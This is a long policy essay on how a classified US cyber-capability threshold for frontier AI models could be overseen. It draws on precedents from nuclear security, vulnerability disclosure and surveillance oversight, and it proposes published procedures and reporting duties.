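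The AI benchmark could have the same problem. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework, and nothing public shows whether the people who set the threshold also handled those comments.

### Mock attacks on the plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests nuclear plants with mock attacks, in which a trained team tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. The secret standard limits how many people the team can have and which weapons and tactics it can use. These tests give some assurance that the standard affects security in practice, although the NRC does not publish the detailed results.

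By November 2005, the commission had tested 20 of the 65 sites under the revised standard. At one test, GAO's auditors considered the plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". They also found that a leak about a planned attack might have improved the guards' performance. The NRC had meanwhile moved from testing each site every eight years to every three.

The NRC's commissioners voted on April 3, 2026, to phase out NRC-led mock attacks by 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Operators will then run the exercises themselves while the NRC observes. An operator that designs the attack on its own plant has an obvious incentive to make it easy. The staff had recommended two exercises in each inspection, but under the approved plan the NRC will observe only one. The commission said its revised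 security inspections would need about half the previous resources (NRC, 2026).

In June the NRC proposed a broader rewrite of its security rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the rewrite would let plant owners "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorists. The NRC says it would cut unnecessary burdens while keeping protection strong. Because the NRC published its proposal, critics could object before the changes took effect, whereas officials could weaken the AI framework without anyone outside the program finding out.

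### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When a government agency discovers a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, who will probably fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other people's computers. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where an "equity" is an agency's interest in the result.

The cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day traces the history of the process in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Under the original charter of 2010, the review board included the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State, among others. Its main steps were:

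1. The agency that finds a flaw sends a description to the board's secretariat and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies cannot agree, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting it.

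This is a fairly good process description, with named decision-makers, deadlines and a way to revise decisions. But the government kept it secret, so outsiders could not complain about missed deadlines. Agencies failed to follow the process between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing flaws in those years and that its reviews did not reach the National Security Council.

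The government revealed the process in 2014 while denying a news report that the NSA had secretly exploited a serious flaw called Heartbleed. It released the charter in 2016 in response to a lawsuit. A 2017 revision put the National Security Council in charge. The revised charter gives priority to the public's interest and the security of important systems unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It also states that disclosure is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases".

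These criteria favor disclosure but leave officials wide discretion. One factor is the danger to critical infrastructure and the public. Katie Moussouris, who advised the government's former Cyber Safety Review Board, points out that no reliable formula exists for measuring this danger. Even Microsoft, where she once worked, has trouble finding out which medical devices or banking machines contain a piece of its code.

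The process also exempts flaws that an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under certain agreements. The agency must report these flaws to the board's chair, but the board does not vote on them. An agency that wants to keep a flaw therefore has a reason to buy it on confidential terms. An equivalent AI framework would review the models that developers submitted but exempt those that agencies had bought for their own use.

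### What the figure of 39 leaves out

A federal law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to publish some figures about the process each year. ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 had entered review in earlier years.

The document does not give the number of flaws that the government kept. If it kept k of them, the share it disclosed was

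39 / (39 + k)

The government had previously claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed. The published figure of 39 disclosures in 2023 is consistent with that rate if the government kept no more than four flaws secret. But it is also consistent with a rate of 50%, if the government kept 39 secret, or 10%, if it kept 351.

Even a disclosure rate above 90% could be misleading, because a government that used every flaw for years before disclosing it could eventually claim to have disclosed them all. Zero Day reports that the board had previously voted to keep the ten older flaws, so agencies may have used them for years. A 2017 study by the research organization RAND found that one set of flaws offered to the government generally lasted seven years or more before the software's maker learned of them or accidentally removed them.

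ODNI's total also counts a trivial flaw the same as one that affects millions of computers. It excludes exempt flaws and doesn't show how agencies voted. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the document, complained that the public does not know how often agencies with an offensive mission outvote those responsible for defense. The intelligence committees receive a classified report with the numbers of flaws submitted and exempted, but Wyden's office considers even this insufficient for proper oversight.

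ODNI could probably publish the total number of flaws kept without much harm. A foreign government would learn something about the scale of American hacking, but it could not use the number to find or fix any of the flaws.

### Which commitments the agencies kept

| Commitment | What supported it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The NRC takes public comment before it changes the design basis threat. | Federal law, which the critics invoked in court | The NRC issued secret orders in 2003, then began a public rulemaking after the critics sued. |
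| The NRC considers the 12 factors that Congress listed. | Federal law, which the critics invoked in court | The NRC discussed air attacks but left them out, and the Ninth Circuit accepted this. |
| The NRC defines what private guards can reasonably handle. | A GAO recommendation | The NRC left the standard undefined. |
| Agencies send software flaws to the review board. | Executive branch policy | Agencies did not follow the procedure between 2010 and 2013. |
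| ODNI publishes yearly figures on flaws disclosed and fixed. | Federal law | Zero Day found only the 2023 figures, although the duty went back to 2018. ODNI had not collected the number fixed. |

The commitments backed by law did better on the whole, but ODNI's missing reports show that a law is not always enough. Public Citizen could go to court when the NRC skipped public comment, and the NRC changed course before the judges ruled. ODNI apparently faced no similar pressure over the vulnerability reports. The rest of the vulnerability process is only policy, so an administration can change it without asking Congress.

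Executive Order 14409 is closer to the vulnerability process than to the nuclear rule. It is a presidential policy that gives developers no enforceable rights, so even if the published procedures were good, developers could not use the order to make officials follow them.

### De Mooy's five questions

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (August 2026), AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it. She accepts that some technical details of the benchmark should stay classified.

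The order publicly defines a covered model as one that has advanced cyber capabilities and has crossed a secret threshold. De Mooy wants officials to publish the types of capability that count, the standard of evidence and the NSA Director's procedure. She also thinks developers should be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether it will face a review.

They could not make that prediction from a capability test, because the finished model does not exist yet. A threshold based on computing power would work better, since a developer can calculate in advance how much computation training will use. An earlier federal rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. But De Mooy acknowledges that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of further training can make a model much more capable. She would therefore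 use a public threshold only to decide which models to examine, and combine it with tests of what they can do.

It is also unclear whether the NSA may assess a model without its developer's consent. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of the assessment, and quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute arguing that the covered label "isn't voluntary at all". The order's text allows this reading because the voluntary framework and the benchmarking process are in separate paragraphs. But for a model still in development, the order's only procedure begins with a request from the developer.

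The order limits government access to 30 days but sets no other time limit. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum for the review, after which the developer would automatically be free to release the model. Developers already have this freedom in theory, but as evidence that practice differs, she cites a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's strongest models. The shutdown followed an export control order, so a time limit in the framework would not have prevented it. Her proposal that officials name the legal authority for any further restriction would be more useful in such a case.

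Officials and developers together choose the trusted partners who get access, without published criteria, so a university that wanted access could not find out how to qualify. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with access in August.

The order provides no procedure for a developer to contest a wrong decision. De Mooy asks for written reasons and an appeal to a different government authority.

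The order does not require the government to tell the public anything. De Mooy wants yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, and prompt notice when a review leads to a restriction. Under her proposal, an agency that fails to report would first have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the program unless Congress renewed it.

ODNI's missing reports support her demand for consequences, but ending the program is a risky penalty because officials who disliked testing AI models could get rid of the tests by neglecting their paperwork. Notifying Congress would be safer, and Congress could still end the program.

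### A process description for the American framework

The White House could publish the following description without revealing a test task. The numbers are suggestions.

1. **Scope:** Any developer may submit a model. The government invites developers to submit every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to resubmit a model after training that substantially improves its cyber capabilities. If open models are exempt, the description explains why.
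2. **Decision-makers:** The NSA Director decides after consulting the officials named in the order. A separate office collects developers' comments on the threshold, and the technical staff complete their own assessment before they read them.
3. **Factors:** The Director considers the test results and intelligence about likely attackers. The developer's political views and its other business with the government are irrelevant.
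4. **Evidence:** Two teams run the full test. A model always qualifies as covered if it can take over a weakly defended corporate network without human help.
5. **Time limits:** The Director decides within 14 days of receiving a working model. If the Director misses the deadline, the model counts as not covered. Government access to a covered model ends after 30 days.
6. **Outcomes:** The model is covered or not covered, or the Director orders one extension of seven days. An agency that wants any other restriction must name the law that allows it.
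7. **Revision:** Officials review the threshold every six months and announce the date of any change. A new threshold applies only to models that developers submit afterward.
8. **Reporting:** Every six months, the government publishes the number of models it reviewed, the number covered, the average length of a review and the criteria for choosing partners. If a report is more than 30 days late, the NSA's inspector general notifies Congress.

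The second sentence of item 4 reveals the most. Like the minimum of 19 attackers that Public Citizen requested, it lets the public know that the threshold is not absurdly high without disclosing where it is. An adversary would learn little from it, since UK AISI has already published the results of models that can do this.

Item 5 carries a different risk, because a dangerous model might not be labeled as covered if the testers were slow. But its developer could already release it without asking the government. The deadline would mainly protect companies that had volunteered, which have the most to lose from an open-ended review.

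The White House could adopt all eight items as policy, but officials could then neglect them as they neglected the vulnerability process. To prevent this, Congress would have to write the deadlines and reporting duties into law and give developers or members of the public the right to enforce them in court.

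## Oversight bodies with access to classified material

The public could not check whether officials had applied a secret threshold correctly, even if Congress wrote deadlines and reporting duties into law. An oversight body whose members have security clearances can check this, because they may read the classified records. Its effectiveness depends on its access to documents, its technical staff, the independence of its appointments and budget, and its right to publish.

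Suppose the head of the agency responsible for the water-utility standard wants to help one developer, whose model breached 27 networks in testing, just under the threshold of 30. An overseer who receives only the signed finding will agree that the model is not covered. One who also has the test logs and engineers on staff could discover that the testers allowed this model three attempts at each network instead of ten. But the overseer may not report this if the agency head can dismiss them or cut their budget. If the agency controls what the overseer publishes, rival developers will not find out. The overseer may still persuade the agency to repeat the test, but outsiders could not verify this.

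The table compares seven American and British bodies by their formal powers.

| Body | What it can see and compel | Technical staff | Appointment and budget | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Agencies must keep them informed, and they can issue subpoenas | Small staffs with broad duties | Voters elect the members, and Congress sets the budget | Can seek a vote to release secrets, but usually negotiate with the agencies |
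| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records, and documents subpoenaed from companies | Auditors and investigators, who can hire specialists | The President can remove most of the important ones after notifying Congress | Publish reports after removing classified material |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, with weaker rights over foreign intelligence | Includes scientists and engineers | The head serves 15 years, and only Congress can remove them | Publishes unclassified versions of secret audits |
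| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Executive branch records, but the Attorney General must issue any subpoena to outsiders | Small staff | The President appoints members for six years, and their protection from removal is in dispute | Must publish as much as secrecy law allows |
| US surveillance court | What the government files, and anything more the judges order | Some outside advisers have technical expertise | The Chief Justice selects sitting federal judges | The executive branch reviews important opinions for release |
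| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Intelligence agencies' material, unless a minister withholds it | Small staff | Parliament appoints members whom the Prime Minister nominates | The Prime Minister can remove sensitive passages |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Records and help from the agencies it inspects | Inspectors and a technology advisory panel | The Prime Minister appoints a senior judge, and the Home Office provides the money | The Prime Minister publishes the annual report and can remove passages |

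### Congress and its auditor

The Senate intelligence committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation program shows how much a determined committee can uncover. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages. The committee concluded that the CIA's coercive methods were ineffective for obtaining intelligence and that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House and Congress.

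The committee published only a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after months of argument with the executive branch over what to black out. The full report remains classified. During the inquiry, CIA employees searched computers that the committee's staff were using, and the agency's own inspector general found that five employees had acted improperly. The committee took more than five years from opening the study to publishing the summary, by which time an AI threshold would be long obsolete.

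The intelligence committees' right to information may not fully cover the AI benchmark. The law requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and testing a company's product may not count as one. The NSA could describe it as cybersecurity work. The armed services committees also oversee the NSA and could ask for the same records. But any committee would have difficulty enforcing a subpoena that the President's party opposes.

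GAO, Congress's auditor, has more technical expertise, and its 2006 nuclear audit showed that it can read a secret standard and publish a useful account of it. Executive Order 14409 gives GAO no role, as Hickok says, but GAO can start an audit without one if a committee requests it. The greater obstacle is an exception to GAO's power to sue agencies that refuse to hand over records. It cannot sue if the records concern activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A President who wanted to keep auditors away from the benchmark could try to use that exception.

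### Inspectors general and the surveillance court

An inspector general works inside an agency and can compare what officials told others with what their own files contain. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general did this with the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, and found at least 17 significant errors or omissions.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved all four applications. Its judges are experienced and have the necessary clearances, but they usually hear only from the government, so they had no practical way of knowing what the FBI had left out.

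The same weakness appeared in the court's supervision of the NSA. In October 2011, Judge John Bates ruled that part of the NSA's internet surveillance was unconstitutional because the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year without adequate protections. He learned of the collection only when the government disclosed it, and he noted that the government had now revealed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program for the third time in under three years. The public could not read his opinion until August 2013.

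Congress tried to improve the surveillance court in 2015 by creating a group of outside advisers with security clearances. A judge must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. A similar adviser could represent a developer's interests in a dispute over the AI threshold, particularly if the developer's own engineers lacked clearances. But the court's advisers see only what the judge considers relevant, so they may not notice an omission in the agency's evidence either.

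The court's approvals also last too long to be a good model for AI testing. Section 702, the law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad through American companies, lapsed on June 12, 2026, but Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expected agencies to continue the surveillance under existing certifications until March 2027. Approving an AI threshold for that long would be risky because the length of cyber tasks that models can complete may double every few months.

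Inspectors general have better access than the court but less job security. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 of them, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued. The Secretary of Defense can also stop the department's inspector general from examining some sensitive national security matters, although Congress must be told. An inspector general who found a serious error in the benchmark could therefore be fired before reporting it.

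### British parliamentary and judicial oversight

The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of British parliamentarians, sent the Prime Minister a report on Russia in October 2019. The committee found that the government had not assessed whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The Prime Minister did not clear the report for publication before the general election that December, so voters could not consider it. Most of the report became public in July 2020. A law that gives an AI overseer the right to publish should therefore limit how long officials can take to review a report.

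The Investigatory Powers Commissioner can intervene earlier. The commissioner's office inspects intelligence agencies, and its judges must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants before they take effect. In 2019, the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, found that MI5, the domestic security service, had handled intercepted data in an "undoubtedly unlawful" way by storing it on systems without proper controls over copying and deletion. Fulford demanded more assurance before his office would approve further warrants, which gave MI5 a strong reason to fix the systems.

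However, MI5 had known about the problem for years before telling him, and his office had meanwhile approved warrants on the assumption that the safeguards worked. Most of the details became public through a lawsuit by Liberty, a civil rights group.

In the Page, NSA and MI5 cases, overseers approved something because an agency gave them an incomplete account. A body that oversees AI testing should therefore receive the complete test logs automatically, instead of having to guess which records to request. Giving it the commissioner's power to withhold approval would also help. For example, a finding that a model is covered could take effect only after an independent judge or engineer confirmed that the testers followed their own procedure.

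### The Privacy Board's report on telephone records

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, or Privacy Board, is the best American test case for a small body with security clearances that studies a secret program and reports to the public. Congress created it after the 9/11 Commission recommended it, and made it an independent agency in 2007. It has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

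In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The agency collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not their contents, and searched these records for contacts of suspected terrorists. The board read classified case files to find out whether the program had helped. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the program had arguably identified an unknown terrorism suspect, but he had not been planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

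Three of the board's five members also concluded that the law did not authorize the program and recommended ending it. The other two disagreed on both points. The surveillance court had been approving the program since 2006 but did not issue an opinion explaining its legal reasoning until August 2013. The court and the board both had access to secret information about the program, yet they reached opposite conclusions about its legality, which is a good reason to have more than one overseer.

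In 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The board deserves only some of the credit, because Edward Snowden's leak had revealed the program in June 2013, and President Obama had already proposed changing it. The report is strong evidence that a cleared board can evaluate a secret program and explain its findings in public, but weaker evidence that a board would find a program's faults without a leak.

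### The removals and the lawsuit

On January 21, 2025, the White House emailed members of the Privacy Board asking them to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused and were fired, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Trump also removed a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join their lawsuit, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. The board was left with one member, two short of a quorum. It kept its legal right to read documents and publish reports, but it could no longer adopt a report.

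The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled on May 21 that the President could remove the two plaintiffs only for cause, such as misconduct. In July, the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the government's appeal. It then put the appeal on hold while the Supreme Court considered a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

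The Supreme Court decided that case in June 2026. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* summarizes the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The dispute over the Privacy Board continued anyway. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 17 that the plaintiffs' lawyer had argued before the appeals court that Congress meant to protect the board. Congress had moved the board out of the President's own office and deleted the clause saying that members served at the President's pleasure.

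The Justice Department replies that the statute contains no clear protection from removal. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court* (2025) reports that the department considers it implausible that Congress created one in 2007. The plaintiffs have the better explanation of why Congress deleted the clause. But Congress's intention may not be enough after the Supreme Court's ruling, so the plaintiffs probably also need to persuade the judges that the ruling does not apply to a board that investigates and advises but does not regulate.

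James (2026) warns in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the case could affect other agencies. The appeal was still undecided in mid-November, and a victory by itself would do little to revive the Privacy Board. Felten's extended term ended in January 2026, so only LeBlanc, whose term runs until January 2028, could return for long. The board would still need two other members to reach a quorum.

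Congress would therefore be safer giving oversight of the AI benchmark to GAO or another congressional body, and closing the gap in GAO's access to intelligence records. It can't safely rely on a new executive branch board, even if the law forbids the President to fire the board's members.

### Federally funded research centers as assessors

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a different way to add outside expertise. The Department of Defense would designate some of its federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors for frontier AI. These centers carry out long-term research for the government, and universities, nonprofit organizations or companies run them. The proposal names four candidates:

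- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The assessors would come between developers and cleared federal agencies, which would still make the final decision. Agencies do the same in FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services after an outside assessment. The candidate assessors already have secure facilities, defense contracts and experience with AI or cybersecurity, so the Federation expects the extra cost and time to be manageable.

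The Federation argues that the centers would have no stake in whether a model is covered, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on money from developers. This is a good argument that they would be independent of AI companies, but not that they would be independent of the defense agencies that fund them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each center must have a long-term strategic relationship with its sponsoring agency. That relationship is supposed to give the center deep knowledge of the agency's needs, but it also gives the center a reason to avoid embarrassing the agency.

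The conflict is most obvious for the Center for Communications and Computing, because the NSA sponsors it. If the center assessed the benchmark, the NSA would be paying the organization that checked the NSA Director's work. Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute have a more distant connection, through the Pentagon's research and engineering office. But the NSA is also part of the Pentagon, which itself wants to use the most advanced models.

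The centers could still improve the test. An engineer at Lincoln Laboratory might notice that the testers had given two models different numbers of attempts, and because the engineer would work for a university, the NSA Director could not simply order a change to the finding. Judged by the four powers, the centers would probably have good access and excellent technical staff but weak independence from their sponsor, whose permission they would usually need to publish. An unwelcome finding would be much harder to suppress if each assessment went to GAO and the intelligence committees at the same time as it went to the NSA.

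Another option is a center outside the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory at the Commerce Department that would study AI security risks and advance the science of AI. The laboratory would also help promote American AI products abroad, which might make it reluctant to announce that an American model was dangerous. If the government created the laboratory, its testing staff should at least be separate from the people promoting exports.

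The October proposal also addresses early access to covered models. NIST would consult the heads of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on their functions. An organization might qualify, for example, because it defends a regional power grid and can keep the model secure. This part of the proposal is easier to adopt because it requires neither a new institution nor access to the test. A rejected utility could check itself against the published criteria, but an overseer would still need to read the confidential messages approving partners to find out whether officials had followed the criteria.

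### CAISSI and the Super Intelligence Force

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has relevant expertise but little independence. The Associated Press reported on November 8, 2026 that the center had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the center's parent institute, has since served as acting director, so nobody's main job is to defend the center's findings.

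The center's small budget and the request that its staff report informally to a White House office weaken it further. The two former officials disclosed the request anonymously, and neither claimed that anyone had changed a test result. But informal reporting makes interference hard to prove, because there may be no written instruction for an inspector general to find. The arrangement would be easier to trust if the White House put its requests in writing and the center could publish its original findings.

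A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put the center into law and authorize its funding. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the center harder to abolish but would not by itself prevent an administration from dismissing its director or withholding its reports.

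The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, has more authority but is not an oversight body. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The force coordinates federal AI policy, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
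- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management

Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Michael works in the NSA's parent department. They may well be able to obtain the benchmark records, but they would be reviewing a program run by their own part of the government. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that their appointments show that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy.

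The force is supposed to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027. The report could explain how the benchmark works, but its announced subject is AI in general, which does not oblige the force to assess the NSA's decisions. The White House Accord does not require such an assessment either, because its commitments apply to companies and not to the government's own test.

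### What Congress has required

As of early December 2026, no enacted law appeared to require a specific report on the classified benchmark, either to the public or to the committees with access to classified material. Executive Order 14409 does not require one either. In August, lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's central role in the testing program but did not identify the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A reporting law could require the NSA to at least name those companies to cleared lawmakers.

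The obvious bill to use is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version for fiscal year 2027, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the final bill.

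The House committee released its first text on May 26, a week before Trump signed the order, so the text could not have been a response to it. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* describes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but the program covers systems across the Defense Department, not the government's judgments about commercial models. A July summary by LawAI lists provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities. LawAI also notes that the previous year's law required a standard way to assess the models the department uses. Congress would not learn through any of these provisions how the NSA sets its threshold for everyone else's models.

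The intelligence bills deal more directly with the NSA's work. The House version would write the agency's AI Security Center into law and bar intelligence agencies from concealing financial information from the congressional intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. The Senate version, which passed committee 14 to 3, would expand oversight of intelligence agencies' own use of AI, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*. With access to budgets, the committees could learn how much the government spends on the benchmark, but not whether it scores two developers' models the same way.

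Another bill, from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would require the Defense Department's largest AI contractors to give it much more information. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that it was material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate. These duties all fall on the companies, and the Pentagon would not have to explain its own decisions.

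Congress could impose similarly precise duties on the NSA. For example, it could require the Director to send the intelligence and armed services committees the threshold, the model's score, the complete test logs and any disagreement among the officials consulted within 30 days of each decision. GAO would receive the same file so that its engineers could repeat part of the analysis. There is also precedent for enforcing such a duty without ending the tests. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes Senate provisions that restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

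Congressional oversight will become politically easier in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and can issue subpoenas without Republican support. But jurisdiction over the benchmark is split among several committees, because the order involves the Treasury, Homeland Security, the NSA and the Commerce Department. A select panel on AI could examine the whole process, and in October the incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled one out. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a panel in November to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

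## Public reports and outside audits

An overseer with a security clearance can compare two developers' test logs, but everyone else depends on what the government, the developers and their auditors publish. They can publish counts of decisions, unclassified summaries of findings, or an auditor's opinion that officials followed a procedure. If the agency behind the water-utility standard announces that it reviewed nine models and found five of them covered, readers learn how often it uses the standard, but not whether it was right about any model. A summary of one decision outlines the reasons for it. An auditor could confirm that the testers allowed every model ten attempts at each network, but the testers could still be applying a foolish threshold of 49 networks out of 50.

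Readers of a summary also have to trust whoever wrote it. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies published a paper on Iraq's weapons programs that drew on a classified estimate. The Senate intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public version left out phrases such as "we judge" and some of the agencies' disagreements, which made the agencies seem more certain than they were. An agency could similarly mislead people about an AI model by announcing that it had crossed the threshold without mentioning that a second team's score was well below it. Someone outside the agency who can read both versions should compare them before publication.

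### Surveillance statistics and court opinions

The United States already publishes statistics about secret surveillance. ODNI released its first annual report in 2014, and a year later Congress made most of the figures mandatory through the USA FREEDOM Act. ODNI reported about 89,000 targets under Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, for 2013 and about 292,000 for 2024. The figures showed the public that the number of targets had more than tripled without identifying any of them.

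Such figures depend on how they are counted. In 2022, ODNI reported that the FBI had searched the Section 702 data for information about Americans up to 3.4 million times in a year, compared with about 1.3 million the year before. Most of the increase came from an inquiry into foreign attacks on critical infrastructure, which involved about 1.9 million search terms for potential victims. The FBI then began counting repeated searches for the same term as one, which cut the figure to just under 3 million. Similarly, an agency that tests an AI model in March and updated versions in June and September could report one review or three, so it should publish its counting rule with the figure.

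The 2015 law also requires the government to review for release every opinion containing a significant interpretation of law by the surveillance court. If officials withhold the whole opinion on national security grounds, they must publish an unclassified statement of the interpretation. An April 2022 opinion, released in May 2023, disclosed that an FBI analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had a sufficient connection to foreign influence. The annual figures could not have shown this, because they combine proper and improper searches. But the public had to wait thirteen months for the opinion, and in 2024 Congress gave officials 180 days to finish reviewing opinions for release.

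The NSA Director will also face questions of interpretation, such as whether a model that got a few hints from a human has really breached a network. Publishing the answers would help developers and pose little security risk, since such answers contain no scores or test tasks.

Companies that receive secret surveillance orders may publish how many they get, but only in bands, using one of four formats set by law. A company that uses bands of 1,000 (such as 0 to 999) can report every six months and separate some types of order. A company that uses the narrowest bands, of 100, must combine all types in one total, for a year that ended at least a year earlier. Under the more detailed formats, a company must also wait 540 days before it counts an order for a product that the government had not targeted before, which keeps spies from noticing that, for example, a new messaging app has become unsafe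 for them.

Every set of bands starts at zero, so readers cannot tell a company that received two orders of some type from one that received none. Twitter wanted to publish exact figures, including zeros, and sued in 2014. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

### An annual report on nine models

Surveillance targets number in the hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies can build a model near the AI threshold, and small numbers are much harder to publish safely. Suppose the water-utility agency reviewed nine models in 2027 from four invented developers, and its files contain these figures:

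| Developer | Models reviewed | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Birch | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cedar | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogwood | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

If the agency published this table, a foreign spy would learn that Cedar's only model has dangerous hacking skills, which matters most if Cedar has not released it yet. Replacing the names with letters would not help, because people who follow the industry know which company has four new models. If the agency blacked out only Cedar's row, a reader could subtract the other rows from the totals and find that Cedar had one model reviewed and one covered. The agency would have to black out Dogwood's row as well, and the reader would then know only that one of the two companies has a covered model.

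Publishing the totals alone protects Cedar better, but other developers can undo this. Suppose Alder and Birch each announce their own results. That accounts for four of the five covered models. Dogwood knows that its own model is not covered, so it can work out that Cedar's is. If Dogwood tells its customers that its model is not covered, they can work it out too, although neither Cedar nor the agency has said anything about Cedar's model.

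If an agency reviewed only one model between January and June, a half-yearly report would in effect reveal that model's result. With so few models, a yearly report is safer.

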